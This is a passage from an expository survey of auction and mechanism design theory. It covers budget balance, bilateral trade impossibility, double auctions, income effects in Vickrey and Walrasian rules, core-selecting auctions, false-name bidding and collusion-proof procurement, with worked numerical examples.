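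### When honesty only has to be best on average

The conflict disappears for joint owners if truthful reporting only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, proposed charging each agent for the average effect their report has on the others.

Suppose two agents jointly own one unit, and their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent with the higher report takes the unit and pays the other half the difference between the squares of their reports. With reports of 0.8 and 0.4, the payment is (0.64 − 0.16)/2 = 0.24. An agent with value v who reports r gains vr − r²/2 plus a constant on average, which is largest when he reports honestly (r = v). The allocation is efficient and no money leaves the group. But an agent with value 0.4 who learned that the other had reported 0.8 would gain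 by lying. An honest report would bring him 0.24, while a report just above 0.8 would win him the unit for almost nothing, a gain of about 0.4.

### One buyer and one seller

This solution fails if one agent already owns the unit, because the owner can refuse to take part and keep it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then guarantee efficient trade without an outside subsidy. They assumed that:

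- One seller has one unit, one buyer wants it, and both have quasi-linear utility.
- Their values are private and independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Neither trader expects to be worse off by taking part.

Under these conditions, no rule has even a Bayesian equilibrium in which the unit changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The overlap in their possible values matters because if the seller's value were always below 40 and the buyer's always above 60, a fixed price of 50 would be efficient.

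Myerson's mediator from the first section faced the same problem and had to cancel some worthwhile trades. The seller's value was equally likely to be 0 or 80, and the buyer's was equally likely to be 100 or 20. Trade is worthwhile for three of the four possible pairs of values, with gains of 100, 20 and 20, so efficient trade would create an average gain of 35.

A seller with value 0 who claims 80 sells half the time at a price of at least 80, so he will report honestly only if he expects to gain at least 40 by doing so. A buyer with value 100 who claims 20 buys half the time at no more than 20, so she must likewise expect at least 40. Each of these types occurs half the time, so honest reporting requires a combined gain of at least 40 on average, 5 more than trade creates. Cancelling one in six of the trades worth 20 lowers the average gain from trade to 33.33, and the gain required for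 honest reporting falls to the same amount.

Under the Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. Each gains the full difference between the two values, so somebody else must cover that amount. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gain from efficient trade and the average subsidy it requires are both 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite found that, without a subsidy, the best rule for this case lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This rule achieves 84% of the possible gain. A fixed price of 1/2 achieves 75% and is strategy-proof.

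### Markets with many traders

Suppose four buyers have values of 10, 8, 6 and 5, and four sellers, each with one unit, have values of 2, 4, 5 and 9. Efficiency requires three trades between the three highest-value buyers and the three lowest-value sellers, for a total gain of 24 − 11 = 13. Any price between 5 and 6 would clear the market.

Under the Vickrey rule, each buyer pays the lowest clearing price, 5, and each seller receives the highest, 6. The market operator loses 1 on each of the three trades, a deficit of 3.

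Preston McAfee's 1992 rule avoids the deficit by sometimes giving up the least valuable efficient trade. It first sets a trial price, the average of the highest value among buyers left out of the efficient trades and the lowest value among sellers left out. Here that price is (5 + 9)/2 = 7. If the buyer and seller in the least valuable efficient trade both accept it, all the efficient trades take place at that price. In this example the buyer, whose value is 6, would refuse, so that trade is given up.

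The rule therefore cancels that buyer's trade with the seller whose value is 5, and uses their two values as the prices for the remaining trades. The other two buyers each pay 6, the other two sellers each receive 5, and the operator keeps 2. The cancelled trade would have produced 1 of the possible total gain of 13. The buyer with value 6 could get a unit by reporting more than 7, but would then pay 7.

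If the last seller's value were 6 instead of 9, the calculated price would be 5.5. All three efficient trades would take place, and the budget would balance exactly.

In *SBBA* (2016), Erel Segal-Halevi, Avinatan Hassidim and Yonatan Aumann developed a version that always balances exactly. In this market, it sets a single price of 6. The buyers with values 10 and 8 buy from two of the three cheapest sellers, chosen at random. The average gain is 10.67, all of which the traders keep. McAfee's rule produces a gain of 12, but the traders keep only 10 of it.

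These losses matter less as markets grow. McAfee's rule cancels at most the least valuable trade, which is worth at most 1/k of the total gain from k trades. The loss is usually much smaller. If n buyers and n sellers have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the total gain is about n/4, while the least valuable trade is worth an amount proportional to 1/n. The share of the gain lost therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n², so ten times as many traders reduce it by a factor of about 100.

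The Vickrey deficit shrinks more slowly as a share of the total gain. In the same market it averages exactly 1/n of the gain, which is all of it with one buyer and one seller and 1% with a hundred of each. The amount of money rises slightly toward 1/4 as the market grows.

### Why exact balance leads to fixed prices

With one buyer and one seller, exact balance means that the buyer pays what the seller receives. Under a strategy-proof rule, a trader's report cannot affect that trader's own price. Both traders face the same price, so neither report can affect it. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, proved that fixed-price rules are essentially the only ones that give both traders a dominant strategy. The planner announces a price, possibly drawn at random, and the two trade if both accept.

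In a larger market, the reports of people who do not trade can help set the price, as in the version of McAfee's rule that balances exactly. Adding more goods does not make this possible. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the fixed-price result, for rules that do not randomize, to a buyer and seller who bargain over several goods and quantities.

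Letting the planner keep a surplus does not help such rules either. Suppose a rule has the traders exchange the unit when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 4, and also when the values are 5 and 9. No fixed price would be acceptable in both cases. The rule would also have to allow trade when the values are 0 and 9. In that case, the buyer could still get the unit by claiming 4, so he can't pay more than 4. The seller could still sell by claiming 5, so she must receive at least 5, and someone else would have to cover the shortfall of at least 1.

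Drexl and Kleiner used this argument to prove that for one buyer and one seller, some fixed price is at least as good for the traders, on average, as any other strategy-proof rule that does not randomize or run a deficit.

Randomization can avoid the deficit in this example. Suppose trade happens with probability 0.9 in each of the first two cases and always happens when the values are 0 and 9. In that last case, the buyer pays 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, and the seller receives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. For some other values, the buyer has to pay more than the seller receives.

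Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) proved in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that rules of this kind can be better for both traders than any fixed price, even after subtracting the wasted money. The advantage can be arbitrarily large for some distributions of values. But no strategy-proof rule that avoids a deficit can guarantee any fixed fraction of the efficient gain from trade for every distribution.

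A fixed price looks better if the measure also includes the value the seller gets from keeping the unit. Babaioff and colleagues report that if the buyer's and seller's values are independent, the best fixed price achieves at least 73.8% of the highest possible average value.

Drexl and Kleiner found that a fixed price can be better than an efficient rule for two joint owners. They considered strategy-proof rules that always assign the unit, do not randomize, never run a deficit and never leave an owner worse off. If the distributions of both owners' values have a monotone hazard rate, the best of these rules makes one owner the default holder and sets a price in advance. Either the other owner has an option to buy at that price, or the sale requires both to agree.

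With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an option price of 1/2 gives the owners 5/8 on average, or 94% of the possible 2/3. The second-price auction leaves them only 1/3, because two agents cannot recover any of the payment through rebates. Always giving the unit to the same owner would yield 1/2, more than the auction does. The hazard-rate condition matters. In an example from Drexl and Kleiner where high values are rare, a rule that wastes some money does slightly better.

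With more agents or less regular distributions, finding the best rule may be computationally hard. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a fixed number of agents and a finite list of possible values and outcomes. If the rule may randomize, a computer can efficiently find the best exactly balanced, strategy-proof rule by linear programming. Conitzer asks whether the same is possible if the rule must be deterministic. If the money can go to a seller, the problem is easy because the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule solves it.

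### Giving buyers shares in the seller

Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) propose a rule for a seller who has legitimate costs but does not need to keep all the profit, such as a public housing authority. Bidders share the profit, and their bids determine how much of it they own. The rule is efficient and strategy-proof, nobody is worse off for taking part, and no bidder prefers another's outcome.

In one example, four bidders value a unit at 30, 27, 22 and 5, and successive units cost 1, 9, 17 and 29 to produce. Efficiency requires producing three units. Any price from 17 to 22 would clear the market, and under the Vickrey rule each winner pays 17. The seller collects 51, spends 27 on production and makes a profit of 24.

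Under the proposed rule, each winner still pays 17 but receives a subsidy of 4, and the loser receives 9. The seller's profit falls to 3, and the bidders share the other 21. The winner with value 22 gains 22 − 17 + 4 = 9, the same as the loser, so neither envies the other.

A schedule set before the auction gives the subsidy for each price. A winner gets the subsidy for the lowest clearing price, 17, and a loser gets the subsidy for the highest, 22. A bidder's report can change the price used for their subsidy only by changing whether they win. The subsidy never falls as the price rises, and it never rises faster than the price, so nobody can profit by winning or losing on purpose.

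The seller can afford the subsidies because some units cost less to produce than the price. The known costs guarantee a certain amount of profit at each price, whatever the bidders' exact values are. Funding subsidies this way requires at least three different marginal costs. A fixed supply, as in Example 1, has only two: zero for each available unit and infinity for any more. In that case, only the Vickrey rule without subsidies meets all of Mackenzie and Trudeau's conditions.

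## Does the Vickrey rule survive when payments change what bidders can afford?

The Vickrey rule relies on quasi-linear utility, which leaves out income effects. These effects are hard to ignore in sales of spectrum licenses. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2025) note in *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices* that bidders paid £22.5 billion for five British licenses in 2000, about 2.5% of the country's GDP. Morimoto and Serizawa (2015) write in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences* that the price of a license often equals or exceeds the bidder's annual revenue.

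Bidders who pay such sums often have to borrow, and the interest makes each further payment more costly. Malik and Mishra (2020), in *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*, add that a telecoms firm must also build a network. Paying more for a license leaves the firm less to invest, which makes the license worth less to it. In both cases the income effect is positive, meaning a bidder would pay more for a unit if she had more money left.

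Income effects can also be negative. Shinozaki and colleagues give the example of low-frequency licenses. Low-frequency signals travel further, so the owner needs fewer base stations, which makes these licenses most attractive to firms short of cash.

### What a unit is worth after earlier payments

With income effects, a bidder no longer has a fixed value for a second unit. Let u(q, t) be her utility from q units and a total payment of t, and let d₂(t) be the most she would pay for a second unit after paying t for the first. Then

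u(1, t) = u(2, t + d₂(t)).

Later units work in the same way. With quasi-linear utility, d₂(t) is the marginal value of the second unit, whatever t is.

Suppose a bidder values two units at 10 and 6, has 10 in cash and pays 25% interest on anything she borrows. If the first unit costs 4 or less, she will pay up to 6 for the second, because she can do so without borrowing. If the first costs 8, she will pay at most 5.20 for the second, because she would have to borrow 3.20 of that and pay 0.80 in interest. If the first takes all her cash, she will pay at most 4.80 for the second.

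Baisa and Essig Aberg (2021), in *Quantifying the Inefficiency of Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, measure the strength of positive income effects with a number k, the most that an extra dollar in hand can raise what a bidder would pay for her next unit. For a bidder who borrows at interest rate r, k is r/(1 + r), or 0.2 in this example. It is 0 with quasi-linear utility and 1 for a bidder who cannot borrow.

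### One unit per agent

The Vickrey rule needs hardly any change if the units are identical and each agent wants only one. Under the generalized Vickrey rule, each agent reports the most they would pay for a unit if they had paid nothing else. The m units go to the agents with the highest reports, and each winner pays the highest rejected report. In Example 1, the agents with values 10 and 8 still win, and each pays 6.

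Agents still cannot gain by misreporting, because no agent's report affects the price he faces. The outcome is also efficient. A winner prefers having the unit and paying 6 to having no unit and paying nothing, so she would want at least 6 to give it up. No loser would pay more than 6, so no trade can benefit both sides. This argument holds whether income effects are positive or negative.

Saitoh and Serizawa, and Sakai in a separate paper, proved in 2008 that if there are more agents than units, the Vickrey rule is the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational without paying subsidies. Its uniqueness under quasi-linear utility therefore carries over to settings where payments change what bidders can afford.

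The planner does lose some freedom in setting fees, however. A Groves rule can include a fee that depends on the other agents' reports, but Morimoto and Serizawa show that with income effects, such a fee can encourage lying. In their example, two agents compete for one unit, and agent 2 must pay an entry fee equal to agent 1's reported value. Agent 1's true value is 4. If agent 1 reports truthfully, agent 2 pays a fee of 4 and is then willing to pay only 2 for the unit, so agent 1 wins it for 2. If agent 1 reports 7 instead, the higher fee reduces what agent 2 is willing to pay to 1, so agent 1 wins the unit for 1.

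### When the objects differ

The generalized Vickrey rule fails once the objects differ, even if each agent wants only one. The following example is based on one by Morimoto and Serizawa. A seller has two licenses, A and B, and each of three firms may buy one. If a firm had paid nothing else, the most it would pay for each license is:

| Firm | License A | License B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
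| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |

Firms 2 and 3 have quasi-linear utility, but firm 1 does not. License A is more useful to firm 1 if the firm can afford a large network, so it would pay 2 more for A than for B when A costs no more than 6. At much higher prices, the firm would have little left to invest and would prefer B.

The generalized Vickrey rule maximizes the total of the values in the table, so firm 1 gets B for 5 and firm 3 gets A for 4. But firm 1 would rather have A for 6 than B for 5. Suppose that firm 1 gets A for 6, firm 2 gets B for 5 and firm 3 is paid 2. The original outcome is inefficient because this change makes firm 1 better off, leaves the other two firms as well off as before, and still gives the seller a net 9. The rule is also not strategy-proof, because firm 1 could have obtained A for 6 by reporting values of 8 for A and 5 for B.

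The Vickrey rule goes wrong because it uses only what a firm would pay if it had no license and had spent nothing. It also needs information about which license the firm would choose at the prices it actually faces. The minimum-price Walrasian rule uses this information. It sets one price for each object so that every bidder can have their favorite option at those prices, including buying nothing, and any object that nobody takes has a price of zero. Several lists of prices may meet these conditions. Demange and Gale showed in 1985 that one of them has the lowest price for every object at once, and the minimum-price rule uses that list.

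A seller can find these prices with an ascending auction. All prices start at zero, and the agents keep stating which objects they want most. A set of objects is overdemanded if more agents want only objects from the set than there are objects in it. The auctioneer raises the prices in the smallest overdemanded set and stops when no set is overdemanded.

In the example, firms 1 and 3 both want only A at first, so only A's price rises. When it reaches 2, firm 1 likes B just as much as A. Three firms now want only A or B, so both prices rise together. The auction ends when A's price is 6 and B's is 4, because firm 3 no longer minds leaving. Firm 1 gets A and firm 2 gets B.

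Morimoto and Serizawa proved that if there are more agents than objects, this is the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and pays no subsidy to losers. The rule also ensures that no group can make all its members better off by misreporting. The proof is harder than with quasi-linear utility, where the efficient allocation does not depend on what anyone pays, so only the payments remain to be found. With income effects, who should get an object depends on the payments, so the two have to be determined together.

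The theorem allows for almost any income effect, but it requires that no bidder can receive more than one object. Some sellers impose this limit themselves, as Britain did in its first spectrum auction (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026, *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*).

Wakabayashi and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of agents and objects, and to sellers who value the objects themselves. If the seller sets each object's reserve price equal to its value to her, the minimum-price Walrasian rule is again the only one with the four properties. The rule would still be strategy-proof with higher reserves, but no longer efficient.

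### Several units per agent

A bidder who wants several identical units has a harder problem. The earlier bidder has values of 10 and 6 and borrows at 25%. If two units are for sale under the Vickrey rule, her first unit costs the lower of her rivals' two highest bids, and her second costs the higher one.

If those bids are 5.90 and 4, she would pay up to 6 for a second unit, so she wants it at 5.90. If they are 5.90 and 5, the first unit leaves her with less cash, and she would pay only 5.80 for the second. A bid of 6 for the second unit is therefore too high in the second case, and a bid of 5.80 is too low in the first. She must bid before she knows her rivals' bids, so she has no dominant strategy. Baisa (2016), in *Overbidding and inefficiencies in multi-unit Vickrey auctions for normal goods*, proved more generally that positive income effects make truthful reporting unsafe under the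 multi-unit Vickrey rule, although bidders still have no reason to misstate what they would pay for a first unit.

Shinozaki and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid the problem, even by asking bidders for more information. Their theorem starts from a domain where the Vickrey rule works, containing every quasi-linear preference in which marginal values either stay the same or fall by less than some amount ε from each unit to the next. If the domain is enlarged by even one preference that has an income effect, positive or negative, and values each further unit strictly less than the last, then no rule on it is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational without subsidizing losers. This holds however small ε is and however weak the income effect.

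### Where the argument breaks

A case with two bidders and two units, based on an example by Shinozaki and colleagues, shows why. Bidder 1 would pay up to 4 for a first unit. After paying t for it, he would pay up to 3 − t/2 for a second. Bidder 2 has quasi-linear utility.

Bidder 1's report cannot change his price list. If he had reported quasi-linear preferences too, only Vickrey prices would work, so he must face Vickrey prices whatever he reports. His first unit therefore costs him bidder 2's value for a second unit, and his second unit costs him bidder 2's value for a first.

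Suppose that bidder 2 values each unit at 2.005. If each bidder gets one unit, bidder 1 pays 2.005 and would then pay at most 1.9975 for a second. Bidder 2 values her unit more than that, so this division is efficient. No other division is efficient, so bidder 2 must get one unit. Individual rationality requires that she pay at most 2.005 for it.

Suppose instead that bidder 2 values a first unit at 2.01 and a second at 1.97. If each bidder again gets one unit, bidder 1 pays only 1.97. The lower price leaves him with more money, so he would pay 2.015 for the other unit. That is more than the 2.01 it is worth to bidder 2, so efficiency requires that bidder 1 get both.

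But bidder 2 can prevent this by reporting a value of 2.005 per unit. She then pays at most 2.005 for a unit worth 2.01 to her, whereas she would get nothing if she reported truthfully. So no efficient rule is strategy-proof here.

This lie works because of an income effect. By exaggerating her value for a second unit, which she does not expect to win, bidder 2 raises the price bidder 1 pays for his first. This makes him look poorer, and so less eager for the unit she does want. With quasi-linear utility, her value for a second unit would still affect what he paid for his first, but not who should get the other one.

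In general, Shinozaki and colleagues first determine what any rule with the four properties must do. When the other bidder has quasi-linear utility, she must face the prices at which bidder 1 would switch from one quantity to the next if every unit cost the same. In the example, he would switch from one unit to two at a price of 2, where 3 − p/2 = p. They then show that the resulting allocation is sometimes inefficient.

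The proof relies on quasi-linear bidders whose second unit can be worth slightly less, or slightly more, than their first. If their marginal values had to be constant, the impossibility would still hold for an odd number of units, but for an even number all four properties could hold with some income effects.

### Cases where a rule still exists

If marginal values never fall, the generalized Vickrey rule keeps all four properties, whatever the income effects. It is then usually efficient for one agent to get every unit, so the agents in effect compete for a single object. The winner has no other winner to trade with and cannot gain by asking for a different number of units. But Shinozaki and colleagues show that adding just one preference with falling marginal values and an income effect makes the four properties incompatible again.

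A rule can also work if the planner already knows a lot about the bidders. In *Efficient multi-unit auctions for normal goods*, Baisa (2020) constructed one for two bidders whose preferences each depend on a single number, so that a bidder who would pay more for one unit would also pay more for the others. This rules out Bidder 2's lie in the example, which lowered her reported value for the first unit while raising it for the second. The impossibility result applies again once preferences can vary in more than one way.

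Malik and Mishra studied agents for whom any bundle of objects is either good enough or useless, such as a firm that needs a certain amount of land for a factory. For these agents, the generalized Vickrey rule works if all income effects are positive but can fail if some are negative. Suppose two units are for sale. Agent 1 needs both and would pay up to 5 for them. Agents 2 and 3 need one each and would pay up to 3. The rule gives agents 2 and 3 a unit each, at a price of 2 per unit. With quasi-linear utility, each would want 3 to give up their unit, and the total of 6 is more than agent 1 would pay.

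When bidders pay less than they were prepared to pay, they have money left over. A positive income effect then raises the amount they want, and a negative one lowers it. If the holders of the two units would each accept 2.40, agent 1 could buy both for 4.80 and everyone would gain.

Another solution is to bundle the units and let each agent buy at most one bundle. Each bundle then counts as a single object, so the minimum-price Walrasian rule is strategy-proof even with income effects. Kazumura and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Shinozaki and Serizawa that only rules of this kind satisfy strategy-proofness, equal treatment, no subsidy and a weaker form of efficiency.

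How well bundling works depends on the choice of bundles. If the seller in Example 2 offers a pair and a single unit, the lowest market-clearing prices are 10 and 6. A buys the pair and B the single unit, exactly as under the Vickrey rule. If she sells all three units together, A gets them for 14 and total value falls from 26 to 19. If she sells them separately, each bidder gets one for nothing and total value is 25. To choose the best bundles, she would need to know something about the bidders' values beforehand.

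### Bidders who cannot borrow

The same difficulty is more extreme when a bidder cannot borrow at any interest rate. Suppose a bidder values each of two units at 10 but has only 12 to spend. After paying 10 for one unit she could pay only 2 for another, so she bids 10 and 2. Her rival bids 7 and 3. Under the Vickrey rule each wins one unit, and she pays 3. She has 9 left and would pay up to that amount for a second unit, which her rival values at only 7.

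She could have won both units for 10 by bidding 10 for each. But if her rival had bid 7 for each, she would have owed 14 with the same bids, which is more than she has.

According to Baisa and Essig Aberg, *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) showed that no multi-unit auction can be both strategy-proof and efficient if such budgets are private information. Making the budgets public helps only in special cases, and later work found that the impossibility remains if marginal values are not constant.

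The theorem by Shinozaki and colleagues does not cover bidders with hard budgets, because it assumes that preferences are continuous, and a hard budget makes an outcome impossible once the payment exceeds it. The two results were proved separately, but both apply only when bidders want several units.

### How much efficiency is at stake?

An impossibility theorem does not measure how much value a good rule must lose. In the two-bidder example, giving the unit to the wrong bidder wasted only 0.005. In *Quantifying the inefficiency of multi-unit auctions for normal goods*, the published version of the 2021 paper, Aberg and Baisa (2025) looked for the largest loss that the Vickrey rule could cause when income effects are positive.

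The analysis assumes only that nobody makes a dominated bid, meaning a bid for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. It does not assume that bidders reach an equilibrium. The weaker the income effects, the fewer undominated bids there are.

Consider again the bidder with values of 10 and 6 and 10 in cash, when two units are for sale. She should never bid more than 6 for a second unit. At 25% interest, she should not bid less than 5.67 either. Her first unit never costs more than her second, so if the second costs less than 5.67, she will have enough cash left to want both. The same calculation for other interest rates gives:

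| Interest rate | k | Sensible bids for the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 5.91 to 6 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 5.67 to 6 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 5.33 to 6 |
| Cannot borrow | 1 | 5 to 6 |

When every bidder's range is narrow, a unit can go to the wrong bidder only if the right one would have paid only slightly more for it. Aberg and Baisa measure the loss by the most money that the bidders and the seller could gain from rearranging the outcome afterwards. They find that the largest possible loss under the Vickrey rule approaches zero as income effects weaken.

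Weaker income effects do not narrow the range of sensible bids under the uniform-price and pay-as-bid rules as they do under the Vickrey rule, because those two rules give bidders reasons to bid below their values even when utility is quasi-linear. Baisa and Essig Aberg found that the worst-case loss is larger under both rules than under the Vickrey rule, though the typical loss may be much smaller under any of the three. The lack of a perfect rule is a weak reason to abandon the Vickrey rule when bidders can borrow cheaply, but a stronger one when many bidders are close to a fixed budget.

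### What fairness adds

Public sellers often have to treat bidders fairly as well as allocate efficiently. In the United States, bidders have sued sellers over auctions that discriminated among them. One of the weakest fairness conditions is equal treatment of equals, which requires that two agents with the same preferences end up equally well off.

Kazumura and colleagues proved that this condition can almost replace efficiency as a requirement. In their setting, the objects differ, there are more agents than objects, and each agent wants at most one object. If a rule is strategy-proof and individually rational, pays no subsidies, treats equals equally and always allocates every object, it must be the minimum-price Walrasian rule. The seller therefore gets an efficient outcome without requiring efficiency directly.

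Each condition is necessary. For example, if the seller let one favored agent take any object for free and then applied the minimum-price Walrasian rule to everyone else, every condition except equal treatment would hold.

The theorem also requires that the seller cannot rule out any kind of income effect. Other rules satisfy the same conditions if utility is always quasi-linear, if all income effects are positive or if the objects are identical. Kurashita and Sakai cite Sakai's 2008 proof that, for identical units, the generalized Vickrey rule is again the only one that qualifies if efficiency is replaced by the stronger fairness condition that nobody prefers another agent's outcome.

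Some fairness conditions conflict with efficiency instead. Egalitarian-equivalence requires one reference outcome (a unit or no unit, with some payment) that every agent finds exactly as good as what they receive. In Example 1, the Vickrey rule does not quite meet this condition. A unit for 6 works as the reference outcome for both winners, who receive exactly that, and for the agent with value 6, who is indifferent between it and nothing. But the agents with values 3 and 1 much prefer nothing.

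The condition would hold if all the losers had the same value. Kurashita and Sakai proved that an egalitarian-equivalent, strategy-proof and individually rational rule that pays no subsidies can allocate units only in that case. For almost any other set of values, nobody gets a unit. The exception is when there is one unit fewer than agents, because then there is only one loser. With four units in Example 1, the winners would pay 1 each, and the agent with value 1 would be indifferent between a unit at that price and nothing. The Vickrey rule is then both efficient and egalitarian-equivalent.

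Kurashita and Sakai also considered relaxing strategy-proofness while keeping efficiency. An efficient rule with the other properties must charge winners their full reported values, so bidders who report honestly gain nothing. The rule may charge the Vickrey price instead only when all the losers have the same value.

Charging winners their full values gives them an obvious reason to lie. Troyan and Morrill (2020) proposed non-obvious manipulability, a condition that rules out only such lies. A lie is obvious if its best possible outcome is better than the best possible outcome of telling the truth, or if its worst possible outcome is better than the worst from telling the truth. When agents want several units, the uniform-price rule meets this condition and pay-as-bid does not.

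Kurashita and Sakai found that a planner can satisfy the condition by charging winners nothing whenever all the losers report a value of zero. An honest agent might then get a unit for free, and no lie could bring anything better. But the agents may know that the losers will almost never all report zero. With the values in Example 1, the rule still charges winners the amount they report, so they can gain by understating their values.

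## Why is the Vickrey rule rare, and do people bid truthfully in it?

When payments hardly affect what bidders can afford, the Vickrey rule is efficient and strategy-proof and never leaves an honest bidder worse off. Yet sellers of several units hardly ever used it when Ausubel and Milgrom reviewed it in 2006. They argued that complexity could not fully explain this, because Chile was buying school milk and London was buying bus services in auctions that were also complex, with suppliers bidding on packages of contracts. They thought a bigger problem was that the rule can raise very little money.

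### Two units for nothing

Suppose two units are for sale. Agent 1 values the pair at 10 but has no use for a single unit. Agents 2 and 3 each want one unit and value it at 10. The Vickrey rule gives agents 2 and 3 one unit each, for a total value of 20.

Without agent 2, the others could get a total value of 10 if either agent 1 received the pair or agent 3 received one unit. With agent 2 present, agent 3 still gets a unit worth 10, so the others lose no value and agent 2 pays nothing. Agent 3 pays nothing for the same reason, so the seller earns nothing.

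Each of the three agents would have paid up to 10 for the two units together, so an ordinary rising auction for the pair would have raised 10. The Vickrey rule would also have raised 10 if agent 3 had not bid, because agents 1 and 2 would then have tied. Agent 3's bid therefore reduced the seller's revenue from 10 to zero.

The seller also has a reason to abandon the result, because it brings in nothing and agent 1 would happily pay 5 for both units. The result is therefore not in the core, which is the set of outcomes where no group could do better by making a deal of its own.

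The problem arises because agent 1's marginal values rise, from 0 for a first unit to 10 for a second. If she valued each unit at 5 instead, agents 2 and 3 would each pay 5 for the unit they took from her, and the seller would earn 10. When marginal values never rise, as in Examples 1 and 2, units are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. Ausubel and Milgrom showed that the Vickrey outcome is always in the core if every bidder treats the units as substitutes. If even one bidder does not, the problem returns for some values of the other bidders.

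An outcome in the core can still leave the seller with no revenue. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, gives the example of three identical licenses and two buyers who want one each. Neither buyer prevents the other from getting a license, so both pay zero.

Maniyar also describes the US Federal Communications Commission's transfer of spectrum from television stations to mobile carriers in 2016 and 2017. Once carriers had won a number of frequency blocks, the Commission used the Vickrey rule to decide which blocks each one got. In one area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for the blocks they preferred and paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of those blocks, so it could have offered the government a better deal. Payments of about $237,000 would have been enough to rule out that deal. Most of the $12.2 million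 was the value of blocks that no rival wanted as much.

A seller can instead choose payments that are always in the core, given the reported values. Robert Day and Peter Cramton proposed in 2012 that the seller find the lowest total payment in the core and then choose the individual payments closest to the Vickrey payments. In the example with agents 1, 2 and 3, the winners must pay at least 10 together to outbid agent 1, so each pays 5.

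This rule is not strategy-proof. If agent 2 reports a value of 4, he still wins, because 4 + 10 is more than agent 1's 10. The Vickrey payments would then be 0 for agent 2 and 6 for agent 3. The closest payments to these that add up to 10 are 2 and 8, so agent 2 pays 3 less by lying. No other choice of payments avoids this problem. Maniyar notes that if the domain is rich enough, an efficient and strategy-proof rule whose outcomes are always in the core has to charge Vickrey payments.

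In *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) reached the core through an auction with rising bids for packages. If everyone bids straightforwardly, the auction ends at the core outcome that earns the seller the least. When the goods are substitutes, nobody gains by bidding differently as long as the others bid straightforwardly, whatever their values are.

### One bidder, two names

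Rising marginal values also let a bidder profit from a false identity. Suppose agent 1 still wants only the pair and values it at 10, but now has a single rival, who values each unit at 2.50. Agent 1 should get the pair, and does if the rival bids honestly.

If the seller can't check identities, the rival can enter as two people who each bid 10 for one unit. These are the same bids as in the zero-revenue example, so both identities win and neither pays. The rival gets units worth 5 for free, and total value falls from 10 to 5. Two separate bidders with values of 2.50 could agree to make the same bids and win, even though both would have lost by bidding honestly.

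Bidding under two names fails when units are substitutes. If agent 1 bid 5 for each unit, the bidder using two names would have to pay 5 for each unit, which is worth only 2.50 to them. A bidder who would have won anyway also gains nothing by using two names. If A in Example 2 bid 10 under one name and 7 under another, each name would count as a competitor of the other, so A would pay 6 per unit, for a total of 12 instead of 10.

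Rising marginal values also reverse the incentive to merge. B and C paid less after merging in Example 2, but if agents 2 and 3 in the zero-revenue example merged, they would pay 10 for the pair, because they would be taking both units from agent 1. They would merge only if merging made the units worth at least 10 more to them, so they might reject a merger that would raise total value.

### Agreements among bidders

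Even when units are substitutes, bidders can gain by coordinating their reports. As Vickrey saw, C in Example 2 can lower its losing bid from 6 to 3 at no cost to itself and save A and B 3 each. If A and B pay C part of their savings, all three are better off.

Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, asked which rules prevent such agreements when a buyer wants identical units from several firms and each additional unit costs a firm more to produce than the last. His main results have counterparts for a seller of identical units.

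If the firms can exchange both money and units, only a fixed price per unit prevents every profitable agreement among them. The buyer sets the price, and each firm supplies as much as it likes. She may also give each firm a sum that does not depend on any report.

Under any rule other than a single fixed price, the firms can profit from side deals. If one firm's report could raise another's price, the second firm could pay the first to change its report. If two firms faced different prices, say 8 and 5, and the second firm could make another unit for 6, it could pass that unit to the first firm to sell for 8, and they could split the gain of 2. But with a fixed price, the buyer can't choose the quantity. A car manufacturer that needs a certain number of wheel bearings might get fewer, or none.

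The buyer has more freedom if the firms can coordinate their reports but can't exchange money or units. Hagen considers this case plausible because antitrust authorities can detect side payments relatively easily. In this case, a rule is group strategy-proof if any joint lie that makes some members of a group better off makes another member worse off.

Group strategy-proofness still rules out efficiency. Hagen shows that under this condition, a joint lie that doesn't change how many units each member of a group supplies or receives can't change their payments either. Suppose a seller must give one unit to one of two agents. Each agent's payment can then depend only on who gets the unit. If agent 1 pays 5 more when he wins than when he loses, he will want the unit whenever he values it at more than 5, but efficiency requires that he get it whenever he values it more than agent 2 does.

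Hagen also found every group strategy-proof rule that treats the firms alike, pays them all the same price per unit and lets each supply as much as it wants at that price. Under each of these rules, the buyer facing n firms sets prices p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(n) in advance. The buyer first asks each firm whether it would supply at least one unit at p(n), and firms that refuse leave. If m firms remain, the buyer offers them p(m), and repeats this until every remaining firm accepts.

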